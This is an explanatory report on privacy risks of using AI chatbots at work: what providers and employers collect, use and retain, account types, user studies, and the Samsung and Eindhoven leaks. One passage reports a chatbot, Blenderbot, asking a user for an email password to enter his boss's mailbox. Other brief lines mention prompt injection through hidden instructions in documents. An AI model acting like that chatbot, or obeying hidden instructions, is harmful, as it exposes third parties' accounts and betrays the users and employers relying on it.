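# Privacy worries about using AI chatbots at work: what is collected, how it is used and how long it is kept

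## What happens to a message typed into a chatbot at work?

An AI chatbot is a service that answers typed or spoken requests using a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Examples include ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Claude. People use them at work to draft letters, summarise reports and write code. Some worry about this, and may fear that somebody is watching what they type or that confidential material will reach people who should not have it. Whether either fear is justified depends on where the text goes, who keeps a copy and what they do with it.

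Two organisations can hold a message typed into a chatbot at work: the provider that runs the chatbot, such as OpenAI, Microsoft, Google or Anthropic, and the employer, which may own the laptop, run the network and pay for the account. A privacy worry can be unfounded about one and well founded about the other. For example, the employer may read a conversation that the provider never looks at.

Suppose a support worker at a telephone company pastes an angry complaint into a chatbot, with the customer's name and account number still in it, and asks for a polite reply. She adds that it should be short, because her manager is in a foul mood and will blame her if the customer writes again. All of this is part of the prompt, which is whatever the user sends to the chatbot. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, also count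 accompanying documents, images and code, so an attached spreadsheet of customers would be part of the prompt too.

The worker is invented, but similar cases have happened. *Caution* (2024), from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes a report from a telecommunications company where an employee had entered a file containing customers' addresses into a chatbot. In another case, an employee of a general practice had entered patients' medical data, against the practice's rules. The municipality of Eindhoven later reported a data leak after staff uploaded personal data about residents and colleagues to public AI tools. *AI in the Workplace* (Westhoeve, 2026) attributes the leak to ignorance and convenience, not malice.

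### From the keyboard to the provider's servers

The message is normally encrypted before it leaves the worker's device. Her browser and the chatbot's website use Transport Layer Security (TLS), the standard method of scrambling web traffic so that only the two ends can read it. Someone in between, such as the person who runs the office network, can usually tell which service she contacted and when, but cannot read what she wrote.

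Some employers deliberately remove that protection through TLS inspection, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *NSA Releases Cyber Advisory* (2019) defines as decrypting traffic, inspecting it and encrypting it again. A browser recognises a website by its certificate, a digital credential. The employer sets up its laptops to trust a certificate of its own, which the inspection system uses to stand in for the chatbot's site before sending the message on over a second encrypted connection. Microsoft's undated documentation for its Global Secure Access service lists preventing data from leaving the organisation among the purposes of inspection, and administrators can switch it on for chosen users or groups. The employer can then read the prompt before the provider receives it, whichever account the worker used. If she types the same words on her own phone over a mobile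 network, they don't cross the employer's network.

The most detailed guide to the rest of the message's route is *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (2025), by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) Support Pool of Experts. External contractors wrote it for the Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, and the views in it are not necessarily the Board's. The guide describes a generic service, so the details differ from one chatbot to the next.

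The provider's web page or app receives the prompt, formats it and passes it to the model, which runs on servers that the provider owns or rents. If the provider rents them from a cloud company, that company's security matters too. Many services also run filters before and after the model to block personal data or harmful requests, and a filter may itself be a language model. The main model splits the prompt into short pieces called tokens and computes a reply using its weights, the numbers set during training.

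Answering a message does not change those weights, so the customer's account number does not become part of the model when the worker presses Enter. It could become part of a future version if the provider includes stored conversations in the training data. When she asks for a softer draft in the same conversation, the service normally sends the model the earlier turns again, including the remark about the manager.

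The reply appears on her screen, and the conversation joins her chat history, a list of past conversations that she can resume. The EDPB Support Pool of Experts explain that the provider may also write the prompt and reply to a separate log, to study the exchange and find errors. The log can hold the same words as the history, but she can see only the history. According to *What You Prompt is What You Get* (2026), prompt cards, a proposed way of documenting prompts, include a warning that a provider can save, log or temporarily store what users send. In 2024, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warned that most companies behind chatbots store everything users enter, often without the user realising it.

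The worker then pastes the reply into the company's customer system and sends it. By lunchtime, the complaint may exist in her chat history, the provider's log, the employer's inspection records and the customer file it came from. Anyone who wants to know what happened to the message has to check each copy separately.

### Collection, use and retention

Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh (2025), in *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms*, grouped many of the concerns they found in online discussions of ChatGPT by stage of the data lifecycle (collection, use or retention). The same stages work for the support worker's message, as long as they are applied to both the employer and the provider.

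The provider collects the complaint, the request and the remark, along with the chatbot's reply. It also collects metadata, which describes her use of the chatbot rather than the content: the time, the device, the network address and the features she used. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) documents how chatbot providers' privacy policies have come to list chat transcripts, the model's outputs and users' feedback on those outputs as personal data that the provider collects. If she marks the reply as bad, the provider collects that too. Her employer also collects data if it inspects traffic or administers the account.

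Use is whatever anyone does with the data after collecting it. Producing the reply is the use she asked for. The provider may also examine the conversation to fix faults or train a model on it, and the employer may search it for leaked customer data. Data collected for a harmless reason can still be used in a way that harms her. For example, an employer might record prompts to catch data leaks and then, months later, find the remark about the manager during a dispute over her appraisal.

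The retention period, the time an organisation keeps data before deleting it, can differ for the chat history, the log and the employer's records. Removing a conversation from the visible list may not delete the other copies. The EDPB Support Pool of Experts warn that logs which accumulate over time can expose patterns about a person or an organisation. A year of prompts might reveal much more than one irritable remark, including when a worker starts and stops work, which tasks she finds hard and how she gets on with her manager.

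### Personal and managed accounts

What each party may do with the message depends heavily on which account she sent it from. A personal account, free or paid, is one she opened and controls under the provider's consumer terms, which are a contract between her and the provider. She can read her history, delete conversations and, where the service offers the choice, refuse to let the provider train on her conversations. The provider's terms govern everything her settings don't cover. Her employer has no administrator access to the account and no contract under which it could require the provider to delete the customer's details.

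A managed account is one that the employer provides and administers under a business contract with the provider. Under an archived version of Anthropic's commercial terms, a person may accept them for an organisation only with the legal authority to bind it, and the services they cover are not for consumer use. Within the limits of the contract, the employer makes most of the decisions that a worker makes in a personal account. In an undated help page, *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account*, OpenAI warns users of its Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare, Business and Teachers plans that their administrator, the person or team in control of the managed accounts, may be able to access, export, retain and delete their data, and may choose to share it with OpenAI to improve its models. OpenAI states in another undated page that an organisation owns and manages the conversations and files in its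 Enterprise workspace. For Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, its *Service Specific Terms* (undated) require the customer, here the employer, to inform users that they are using an administered service.

European data protection law calls the party that decides why and how to process personal data the controller, and a party that handles the data on the controller's behalf and instructions a processor. On an undated page about its Team and Enterprise plans, Anthropic describes the business customer as the controller and itself as the processor. In its Guidelines 07/2020, however, the EDPB says that the roles depend on what each party actually does, so a company that decides the purpose is a controller whatever the contract calls it. A provider that keeps conversations for its own purposes, such as improving its model, therefore becomes a controller alongside the employer. The EDPB Support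 Pool of Experts thinks this is the case for most services in which the provider owns the model and its training data.

An employer is probably responsible for the customer's data in the message even if the worker used a personal account, which the employer has no power to open. The EDPB presumes that an organisation controls the processing its employees carry out as part of its activities, except when an employee takes the data for their own purposes, for instance to set up a rival business. Answering a complaint is clearly part of the employer's activities. In its *Checklist for the use of LLM-based chatbots* (2023), the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection, the regulator for the German city-state, likewise told organisations that if they set no rules, they must expect uncontrolled use of chatbots and may be liable for it.

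Using a personal account does not hide a message from an employer that inspects the work laptop it was typed on, and a managed account puts the message in the employer's workspace even when the worker uses their own phone. OpenAI states that switching between a personal and a managed account does not move chats or files from one to the other. However, if an organisation claims the email domain an employee used to open an account, that account may become managed, and the administrator may gain access to the data associated with it.

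### Three interests in one message

"Privacy" is a loose word for what is at stake here, because the message touches at least three interests and they belong to different people. The worker has an interest in her remark, and in the record of how she works. The customer has an interest in the name, the account number and the story of the complaint. He has no account with the provider and chose none of the settings, and as the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens point out, he will not know what the provider does with his data. The employer has an interest in confidentiality, which reaches beyond personal data: the complaint may reveal a fault in the network that the company has not announced. (The manager has a stake as well, being an identifiable person about whom someone has written something unflattering.)

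Who counts as trusted depends on which of these interests is at stake. Ganesh and colleagues use the term "trusted local environment" for everything the user trusts with the data. In one of their examples, an employee handles confidential documents with a company tool built on an outside model, and the trusted environment includes the company's infrastructure but not the model. That boundary is right for the customer's account number, which the company already holds, but wrong for the remark about the manager, which the worker would especially want to keep out of the company's infrastructure.

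Many protective measures therefore help one party at the expense of another. Traffic inspection can stop the account number from leaving the company's network, but it has to read the remark to do so. Moving staff to managed accounts puts the customer's data under a contract the employer can enforce, but it may also let the administrator see conversations that would have been hidden in a personal account. If a worker switches to her personal account to avoid this, the customer's data she enters there is no longer covered by that contract.

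A 2023 checklist from the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection advised organisations to provide work accounts, if possible without individuals' names, because an employee who signs up with private details lets the provider build a profile of that employee. When several people share such an account, each can read what the others typed, so the checklist also advised turning off the chat history.

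Redaction, the removal or replacement of names and other sensitive details before a message is sent, mainly protects the customer, and only partly. The Hamburg checklist gives the example of a request to draft a middling job reference for a salesman at a particular car dealership. The request doesn't name him, but someone who knows which company sent it, and when, may be able to work out who he is. A complaint about a three-week outage on a named street could identify a customer in the same way. Redaction also has a drawback for the worker. In the set-up that Ganesh and colleagues describe, the redaction tool sits on the trusted side and receives the original text, so if the employer runs the tool, the remark about the manager passes through the employer's systems in full before the provider receives a cleaned version.

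Workers, customers and employers also have different interests in early deletion. It limits what a thief or a curious manager could find later, which suits the worker and usually the customer. An employer that has to establish whether an account number leaked would rather have the record. The customer sometimes would too, because the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection (2024) takes the view that people's rights to access, correct or erase their data can cover a chatbot's inputs and outputs, and a request for access is of little use once the conversation has been deleted.

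## What do users say they worry about?

In the largest study of chatbot users' privacy worries, Ali and colleagues collected about 2.5 million posts from r/ChatGPT, the biggest chatbot forum on the discussion site Reddit, written between December 2022 and July 2024. The posts are good evidence of what worries people, because no interviewer prompted them. They are weaker evidence about employees, because Reddit users post under pseudonyms and their jobs are mostly unknown. The evidence on worries about work, and about the employer in particular, comes from smaller studies, most of which gathered their data in 2023 or 2024.

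### Worries on Reddit

To find posts on the forum about security or privacy, Ali and colleagues drew up 118 keywords and phrases, sampled 600 posts that contained them and 600 that did not, and labelled them all by hand. Of these, 209 concerned security or privacy. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, on the labelled posts and ran it over the whole collection. It picked out 30,240 posts, or 1.2% of the total, by 18,851 users. In tests, about 17% of the posts it flagged were false alarms, and it missed about 19% of the relevant ones. Those tests used the hand-labelled sample, half of which contained a keyword by design, so the error rate across the whole forum could be different.

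Two of the researchers then read flagged posts together and listed the worries they found, stopping after 440 posts, when further reading turned up nothing new. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, used this list to label all 30,240 posts. The researchers checked its labels on 100 posts it had not been given before and found 98.5% accuracy.

| Worry | Share of the 30,240 posts | What people wrote about |
|---|---|---|
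| Data collection | 43.7% | What the provider gathers, from names and locations to business plans |
| Security | 28.9% | Bugs, breaches, attacks on apps built on chatbots, flaws in AI-written code |
| Data use | 22.5% | Model training, human reviewers, sharing with advertisers or governments |
| Transparency and control | 11.1% | Confusing settings, unannounced policy changes |
| Legal compliance | 9.6% | European data protection law, US health privacy law |
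| Data retention | 9.5% | Doubts that deleting a chat really erases it |

The shares add up to about 125% because one post can express several worries. They are percentages of the posts about security and privacy, and someone who posts ten complaints is counted ten times. The 43.7% for collection therefore doesn't show how many ChatGPT users, or employees, worry about it. Posts expressing that worry make up about half a percent of everything on the forum.

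The bottom three rows are too close to rank reliably. In a check against the 440 hand-coded posts, 29% of the posts that GPT-4o assigned to transparency and control did not belong there. That error is larger than the gap between that row and the two below it.

### Tracking and company secrets

One worry that bears directly on work is that the chatbot monitors what people do elsewhere on their devices. Some users suspected ChatGPT of tracking their browsing, reading their GPS location or drawing on their other apps, usually after a reply included something they had not told it. One was startled when it named their university, and another when it correctly guessed their town. Another user speculated that Microsoft's Copilot already had their data from Outlook and Teams, which many offices use for email and messaging.

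The other worry is the exposure of company data. People who worked with business plans, internal emails or trade secrets called chatbots at work a "corporate nightmare". One asked whether lawyers who used them were breaking client confidentiality. A programmer wanted to know how to get help with patented code without exposing it outside the company. Paid business subscriptions did not reassure everybody. One user had read OpenAI's policy for ChatGPT Team, a business subscription launched in early 2024, and objected that OpenAI's staff and others could still view the data, even though OpenAI did not train on it. These worries are probably more common on the forum than GPT-4o's labels indicate, since it missed about a fifth of them in the check against hand-coded posts.

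In nearly all of these posts, users fear the provider or somebody who gets the data from the provider. Ali and colleagues report that users named affiliated companies, data brokers, advertisers and government authorities as third parties, but not employers. When users do mention an employer, they worry about being caught and punished for the leak, rather than about the employer reading their chats. One user warned that anyone caught using ChatGPT in a day job was "probably in material breach of your employment contract".

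This may be partly because OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise only in late August 2023, so for much of the time the posts cover, few employers had managed accounts they could inspect.

### Four attitudes, and what sets people talking

Ali and colleagues describe four very different attitudes among people who know about the same risk. Cautious users strip names out of prompts, turn off training, delete their history or run an open model on their own computer. Inquisitive users want to know more first, and some ask the chatbot. One asked ChatGPT whether it really deleted chat history. It said yes, but that is weak evidence because a chatbot cannot inspect its provider's servers. Privacy-dismissive users think the benefits outweigh the risks, and some resent European privacy law for delaying new features. Resigned users do mind, but have stopped resisting. One wrote, "If I want the latest tech,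 I have to sell my soul/privacy."

Users who dismiss privacy risks and users who are resigned to them may paste the same things into a chatbot, so behaviour alone does not show who is worried. This matters at work, where employees may have little choice about using the tool. Ali and colleagues did not count how many posts expressed each attitude, so we cannot tell from their work whether resignation is common.

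They did test what sets off the discussions. They listed 38 events between November 2022 and July 2024, including product launches, bans and security failures, and fitted a regression to the daily number of posts in the seven weeks before and after each one:

posts on day *t* = *a* + *b·t* + *c·D* + *d·(t × D)*

*D* is 0 before the event and 1 after it. The coefficient *b* is the trend before the event, *c* is the immediate jump, and *d* is the change in the trend afterwards. They used a stricter threshold for statistical significance because they ran many tests.

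Posts about company information increased after OpenAI opened its models to outside developers in March 2023, and again after reports in April that Samsung employees had leaked company data to ChatGPT. They also increased after Meta released Llama 2, a model that companies could run on their own machines, in July, and after the launch of ChatGPT Enterprise. Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI prompted discussion of data sharing, and Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT prompted discussion of European law.

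An increase in posts does not necessarily mean that users became more worried. Llama 2 and ChatGPT Enterprise both came with promises of more confidentiality for companies, which led people to discuss it. The regression also cannot cleanly separate the effects of the developer access, a bug that showed users the titles of strangers' conversations, the Italian ban and the Samsung reports, because they all came within seven weeks of each other in March and April 2023.

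### Valid, resolved and mistaken worries

Ali and colleagues compared the worries with providers' documentation, privacy policies and published research, and sorted them into three kinds. In their 2025 paper, they judged several to be valid. Models can memorise passages from their training data and repeat them, which also makes it hard to erase someone's data on request. Attackers can manipulate chatbots into revealing hidden information. ChatGPT's default settings allowed users' conversations to be used for training, although they also note that some providers exclude business customers' conversations.

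Other worries had once been justified, but OpenAI had since fixed the bug that exposed conversation titles and had stopped making people give up their chat history if they opted out of having their chats used for training.

Some users believed that chatbots read GPS location without permission, or that OpenAI withheld features from people who opted out of training. The researchers found no evidence for either belief.

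The sorting is useful, but it relies heavily on what providers publish. A privacy policy shows what a company commits to doing, so it can't resolve a user's suspicion that the company does something else. A mistaken worry can also have some basis. The user whose town ChatGPT guessed was probably wrong about GPS, but the network address in a provider's metadata often reveals a person's approximate location.

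### Interviews from 2023

Interviews, unlike the Reddit posts, can show what people with known jobs think about using a chatbot for those jobs. For *Security and Privacy Perspectives on Using ChatGPT at the Workplace*, Kimbel, Glas and Pernul interviewed 17 people from 15 organisations in Germany between September and November 2023. The interviewees included software developers, engineers, a primary school teacher and two chief executives. All but one used the free version of ChatGPT, and only two reported any guidelines at work.

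Most knew that OpenAI used their conversations to improve its models, but had only a vague idea of how. Only two mentioned that OpenAI's staff might read them. One, the head of a very small firm, imagined "a guy sitting behind it reading all your conversations". Four suspected that OpenAI might make money from the data, for example through targeted advertising. Some worried that company information could appear in answers to other users. They disagreed about whether the data was stored in Europe or the United States, and some who assumed it was in the United States thought OpenAI could get around European law by keeping it there.

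Others were untroubled. Three welcomed the use of their data because it would give them a better model, and two did not care because other platforms already collected so much. Most interviewees, 14 in all, had never heard of the setting that stopped OpenAI from training on their chats, and only two of them showed any interest when the interviewer explained it. Some of the others wanted to keep their chat history, which they would have lost if they had used the setting at that time. One showed the kind of resignation seen on Reddit and did not believe the setting worked: "I don't trust it anyway, I just leave it on."

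All 17 participants agreed that they should keep sensitive data out of ChatGPT, and some replaced names or figures before sending a prompt. One participant doubted that this care would last, because people stop thinking about a tool they use every day.

Kimbel and colleagues do not report any participant being afraid of their own employer, but their study cannot rule out this fear among German employees. The interviews covered company guidelines, awareness of risks and protective habits, but did not include monitoring at work as a separate topic. The participants used accounts that their employers could not open. The researchers recruited them through their own networks and social media, and their average age was 27. The study included only people who used ChatGPT for work, which left out anyone too worried to use it.

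A fear involving a boss came up in interviews from the spring of 2023. *User Privacy Harms and Risks in Conversational AI* (Gumusel, Zhou and Sanfilippo, 2024) reports on 13 people recruited at universities in the American Midwest. Each chose a personal topic and discussed it for 15 minutes each with Blenderbot, an experimental chatbot from Meta, and ChatGPT. They were then interviewed about privacy. One man asked Blenderbot to help him persuade his boss to give him a raise. It told him that his secret was safe and asked for an email address and password so that it could get into the boss's mailbox.

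After talking to Blenderbot, one man said, "I even worried that he was going to call my boss." He said he had held back as a result.

He feared that the chatbot would pass his words on to his employer, not that his employer would look them up. His fear also followed a bizarre request from a system that behaved unlike a current work chatbot. Once he felt that the chatbot was watching him, he imagined his boss hearing about it, which shows that the two audiences can merge in a user's mind. We can't tell from this episode how often that happens. Gumusel and colleagues were looking for kinds of harm and listed nine harms and nine risks, but they did not try to measure how common any of them was.

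### What surveys find, and what they suggest to people

Surveys produce much higher figures than Reddit posts, partly because researchers ask people directly about their worries. In April 2024, Shome and Wong surveyed 86 students, faculty and staff at the Georgia Institute of Technology, most of them graduate students, for *Learning Too Much About Me*. More than 73% worried that a provider could build a profile from their queries, link it to them and perhaps use it against them, for instance by raising their insurance rates.

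The questionnaire probably encouraged such answers. The invitation announced an emphasis on security and privacy, and one of the last questions, "What privacy concerns do you have about Generative AI chatbots?", required a written answer. Anyone who had never thought about the matter would have had to come up with a concern or explain that they had none. When Shome and Wong asked people to rate their concern from 1 to 5, the answers were milder. Graduate students averaged 3.56 and undergraduates 3.08, and both groups were slightly less concerned about chatbots than about privacy in general.

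In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger and more careful survey of 300 ChatGPT users in the United States. They used the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that information is private when it flows according to the norms of the setting where it was shared. For example, a patient expects a doctor to discuss their symptoms with a specialist, but not with the patient's manager. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the conditions under which it is shared.

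Tran and colleagues showed each participant 30 short scenarios in which somebody shared the participant's ChatGPT conversations. To see which details mattered, they randomly varied seven: the recipient, the country, the purpose, the type of conversation, whether the participant had been asked or told, whether the conversations were anonymous, and whether identifying details had been removed. Participants rated each scenario from 0 to 100 for how appropriate it was and how much it would concern them. The average ratings were 37.6 for appropriateness and 67.3 for concern.

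Only the conditions of sharing made a detectable difference to participants' ratings of appropriateness. Collecting data without telling people lowered ratings by about four points compared with asking for consent first, and leaving identifying details in lowered them by about two. The type of recipient (a hospital, an insurer, a government agency or a big technology company) made no detectable difference. Participants rated conversations about their jobs almost the same as conversations overall.

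Tran and colleagues suggest that people may object to their chats being shared no matter who receives them, or that the stories may not have included the distinctions people care about. Participants may also have stopped noticing the details after a dozen near-identical paragraphs. Even the effects the study did find are small on a 100-point scale. For work, the most important gap is that the list of recipients did not include the employer. People might consider a conversation about their job much more sensitive if their manager received it.

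In the survey, 82% of participants rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, which put them above emails and below text messages. Participants answered this question at the end, after each had read 30 stories about strangers obtaining their chats. Some would surely have said the same at the start, but the figure doesn't show what users think when nobody has raised the subject. In the same survey, 47% said they discussed health with ChatGPT and 35% said they discussed their finances.

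*Chat First, Worry Later* (Nirschl, Glas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT in their jobs. Judging by the details the paper gives about OpenAI's business plans, the survey dates from early 2024. More worried people used ChatGPT a little less often and for fewer kinds of task. The link was weak, with differences in worry accounting for only about 2% of the differences in how often people used it.

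The link was stronger among the 121 people whose employer had no policy on AI tools, or none they knew of, and did not appear among the 103 whose employer had one. Nirschl and colleagues infer that employees without rules fall back on their own judgement. That is plausible, but finding a link in one fairly small group and not in another is weak evidence that the groups differ. Another limitation is that their scale measured worry about giving personal information to outsiders on the internet, so an employee who trusted OpenAI but feared their boss could have scored low.

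The same participants knew little about what worried them. They correctly answered 36% of eleven true-or-false questions about OpenAI's privacy policy and how ChatGPT works. Nirschl and colleagues report that 90% wrongly believed the policy guaranteed anonymity for personal information, but some of these participants may have been unsure, because the scoring counted "unsure" as a wrong answer.

Knowing more about data practices would not necessarily make people more worried. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who used chatbots for emotional support, found that those who knew a lot about providers' data practices were not reliably more concerned or more careful. Someone could understand the terms and still decide that the help is worth it.

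### Fear of the employer

None of these surveys asked employees separately how much they feared the provider and how much they feared their employer. Research on chatbot privacy at work is still at an early stage. *Generative AI in the Workplace* (Kartal and Farshadkhah, 2025) sets out a plan for a questionnaire on employees' awareness and perception of the risks, but has no results yet. The existing evidence on fear of the employer comes from studies that were mostly about other topics.

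The closest study is *Generative AI Uses and Risks for Knowledge Workers in a Science Organization* (2025), which reports on 66 survey responses and 22 interviews from around 2024 at Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The laboratory gave staff its own chatbot, Argo, which ran on a private copy of OpenAI's models. In the survey, 42% mentioned concerns about privacy or security and 33% said they had none. Some (18%) said they weren't worried as long as they used tools the laboratory had declared secure. A facilities engineer trusted Argo with personal information more than he trusted a private company.

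Many of these people therefore saw their employer as the safe party. One safety employee did worry about who inside the laboratory could read his chats. He was glad that Argo stored no chat history, because otherwise several thousand people might be able to see it, including anything that someone should not have typed. His worry was more about colleagues and careless access than about monitoring by a manager. The laboratory did log metadata under each user's name, including the time and length of every query, but not the text.

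Staff at a laboratory that handles classified research are used to strict rules about information, and those who answered were early adopters. Workers who distrust their management or fear for their jobs might see an in-house chatbot very differently.

An experiment, *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), comes closer to the fear of being judged. Workers doing a task relied less on AI recommendations when an evaluator could see how much they used them, even though this made their work worse. When workers acted as evaluators, they marked people down for using AI. On average, using three extra AI recommendations counted against people slightly more than one wrong answer did. The evaluators didn't need to see anybody's prompts, only how much each person had used AI. A promise that nobody reads the chats would therefore not address this fear if the employer can still see usage figures.

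Press reports from the autumn of 2026 describe similar worries. *Younger workers are hiding AI usage from bosses* (Cawley, 2026) describes people who conceal their use of AI in the hope of keeping their jobs. *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs…* (Cawley, 2026) reports Anthropic's view that leaders who push the technology can leave staff feeling watched. Employees may therefore worry about using a chatbot too much or too little, depending on their manager.

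Workers also want to know when they are being monitored. Cawley (2026), in *Almost all workers want their employers to legally have to disclose AI monitoring*, reports near-unanimous support for a legal duty of disclosure. This support is weaker evidence of fear than it looks, because people can want to be told about monitoring without expecting harm from it, and staff monitoring covers much more than chatbot prompts.

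Surveillance also came up repeatedly in *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025), which explored reactions to "manager clones", AI agents that would stand in for a manager in dealings with staff. One participant said workers could feel they had two bosses, one of whom "keeps asking endless questions". Participants suggested a protected right to insist on dealing with a human. They were reacting to a manager's tool, so their worries do not apply directly to a chatbot that a worker uses to draft an email, although the two are harder to separate when the employer supplies both.

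The clearest descriptions so far of the worry that an employer will read what someone typed come from commentary. In *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness*, Illingworth (2026) argues that employees should treat everything they enter into a work chatbot as a record that somebody else controls, and lists things they may regret entering: health questions, a job application, a grievance about a manager. The support worker's remark about her manager's foul mood would fit that list.

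Illingworth also wrote in September 2026 that no employer had yet been shown to have disciplined an employee over the contents of chats in a company AI tool. This is a reason to worry less, but such cases may go unreported, because disciplinary proceedings are usually confidential and an employer could act on something in a chat log without saying where it found it.

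## What work data do employees enter, and how do they protect it?

People who worry about chatbots may still enter sensitive material into them. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) asked people in the UK what they enter. In June and July 2024 they screened 3,270 adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity, and found that 36% used a chatbot at least once a week. After removing people who answered carelessly or too fast, they had 906 regular users, 601 of whom used chatbots at work.

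Of those 601, about three quarters had pasted or uploaded content, usually text but also documents (31%) and images (26%). Some 39% had shared material they had not created themselves, such as someone else's report or email. This puts other people's information at risk. It is also a security risk, because a chatbot can follow instructions that an outsider has hidden in a document.

The risk is greater if the chatbot can access other programs. Some 23.6% of the work users had given it such access, most often to office software, a calendar or email. A chatbot connected to an inbox can retrieve messages that employees never pasted, so they can no longer limit what the provider receives by wording their prompts carefully. About 12% of work users had both connected the chatbot to a program and given it material from elsewhere.

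Grosse and Ebert also asked how often people edited sensitive details out of their prompts.

| Answer | At work (601 people) | In free time (763 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Enters nothing sensitive | 28.8% | 36.7% |
| Always redacts | 22.3% | 13.0% |
| Sometimes redacts | 20.0% | 12.8% |
| Rarely redacts | 10.2% | 11.7% |
| Never redacts | 18.8% | 25.8% |

People were more careful at work than at home, but only about half of the work users said they never entered sensitive details or always redacted them. The rest said they sent sensitive details unedited at least some of the time.

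The same people sounded more cautious when asked about particular kinds of data. At least 92% said they had never entered a password, a bank account number or a passport number at work. But the list was mainly personal details like these, so somebody who had pasted in a client's contract could truthfully answer "never" to most of it. The remaining few per cent still matter, because a single password can give access to a whole system.

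Worry was somewhat linked to behaviour. Employees' answers to one of the two questions about concern predicted whether they redacted always or very often at work, but no factor that Grosse and Ebert tested predicted who shared more sensitive data. Nirschl and colleagues found a similarly weak link between worry and how much European employees used ChatGPT.

### Why the true figures may be higher

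People can only report what they recognise as sensitive. Grosse and Ebert give the example of someone who asks, "I'm suffering from depression, what can I do?" and may not think of this as sharing health data. At work, an employee who asks a chatbot for help with a tactful email to a client that is about to close its Leeds office has disclosed the closure, even if the email contains no names or figures.

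Real conversations suggest that people often share identifying details with chatbots. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) analysed chats that users had agreed to make public in return for free access to a chatbot. They found identifying details in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code. Somebody translating a letter may be focused on the language and overlook the address at the top. These users were not necessarily employees, but people also translate letters and edit code at work.

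Some people also give the answer that makes them look responsible. Grosse and Ebert kept their survey anonymous to reduce this effect, and Kimbel and colleagues warn that it may have affected their interviews with German employees, which were face to face or by video. Long conversations can also reveal sensitive information, because a reader can combine remarks that are harmless on their own. Grosse and Ebert therefore regard their figures on data sharing as conservative.

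The survey had no question about which kind of account people used for sensitive material. An employee who uploaded a customer file to a managed account counts the same as one who used a free personal account, so the results can't show how much of this material went somewhere the employer had not approved.

### Unapproved use

Employees' use of AI tools that their employer has not authorised is often called shadow AI. The largest survey on it is *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne with KPMG, a consulting firm that sells advice on AI. The survey covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Almost half of the employees admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy, including uploading sensitive company information to free public tools, and 57% said they had hidden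 their use of AI and presented its output as their own work.

The 57% figure measures concealment of AI use, not what data employees enter. An employee may hide their use of an approved tool just to get credit for the writing. But concealment still matters for confidentiality, because an employer cannot ask a provider to delete a file if it doesn't know an employee uploaded it.

Unapproved chatbot use sometimes breaks an employer's rules, but some employers have no rules on it. In August 2024, the Dutch data protection authority warned employers about data leaks through chatbots. According to the Dutch IT news site Computable, the authority observed that employees often used chatbots on their own initiative and against agreements with their employer. The law firm Pinsent Masons' *Dutch DPA warns employers of AI data breaches* reports that many businesses had no policy yet. In the Melbourne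 survey, only 40% of employees said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI.

### Samsung, 2023

In the best-known case, Samsung's semiconductor division allowed staff to use ChatGPT in March 2023 and, according to Korean press reports, recorded three disclosures within about three weeks. One employee pasted in source code from a faulty database program and asked for a fix. Another entered code for identifying defective equipment and asked ChatGPT to improve it. A third turned a recording of an internal meeting into text and asked ChatGPT for minutes.

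Samsung first limited each prompt to 1,024 bytes, or roughly 170 words of English. This would prevent staff from pasting in a long program or a meeting transcript, but not a password or a short trade secret. At the start of May, Bloomberg reported that Samsung had banned generative AI tools on company devices and internal networks. In a memo, Samsung also told staff not to enter company information into such tools on their own devices, and threatened to dismiss those who broke the rules. Samsung worried that it could not easily retrieve or delete data on outside servers, and that the data might reach other users.

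In the Samsung "leak", employees sent confidential material to OpenAI without the company's consent, so Samsung lost control of it. No published report has shown that another ChatGPT user or a competitor obtained the code.

The three employees were using ChatGPT for tasks it does well. Removing names would have helped little, because the code and the meeting discussion were themselves confidential. In November 2023 Samsung presented Gauss, its own family of AI models, intended partly for its employees.

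### Eindhoven, 2025

The municipality of Eindhoven analysed the use of public AI websites from 23 September to 23 October 2025 and found that staff had uploaded many files containing personal data about colleagues and residents. The residents had no say in this. The files included CVs, internal reports and files under the Youth Act, the Dutch law under which municipalities arrange care for children and families. Most of the uploaded files came from social services. *Privacy and LLMs*, by Lintermans, whose company sells AI workshops, gives the most detailed account in English and cites a letter to the council.

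The municipality reported the leak to the data protection authority on the last day of that period. It blocked ChatGPT and other public AI sites, allowed staff to use only Copilot within its own secured environment, tightened its monitoring and asked OpenAI to delete the files. It could not establish how much staff had uploaded before 23 September, so it could not individually inform the people affected, and a family whose youth care file went to a chatbot that summer may never find out.

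The municipality had particular reason to be careful. A letter to it from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Reactie voortgangsrapportage geïntensiveerd toezicht* (2024), shows that the authority had placed it under closer supervision in March 2023. Data leaks were one of the five subjects on which the authority was judging its progress. After two and a half years of that supervision, employees were still uploading the files.

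According to Lintermans, the municipality also acknowledged that staff had used the tools to improve their work and public services. An employee who uses one to summarise a long youth care file may be trying to help the family sooner.

### Keeping sensitive tasks away from the chatbot

The simplest protection is to use a chatbot only for work that involves no sensitive data. Seven of the 17 employees Kimbel and colleagues interviewed in 2023 relied on this alone. Some used ChatGPT like a search engine, and others used it for texts that their employer was going to publish anyway.

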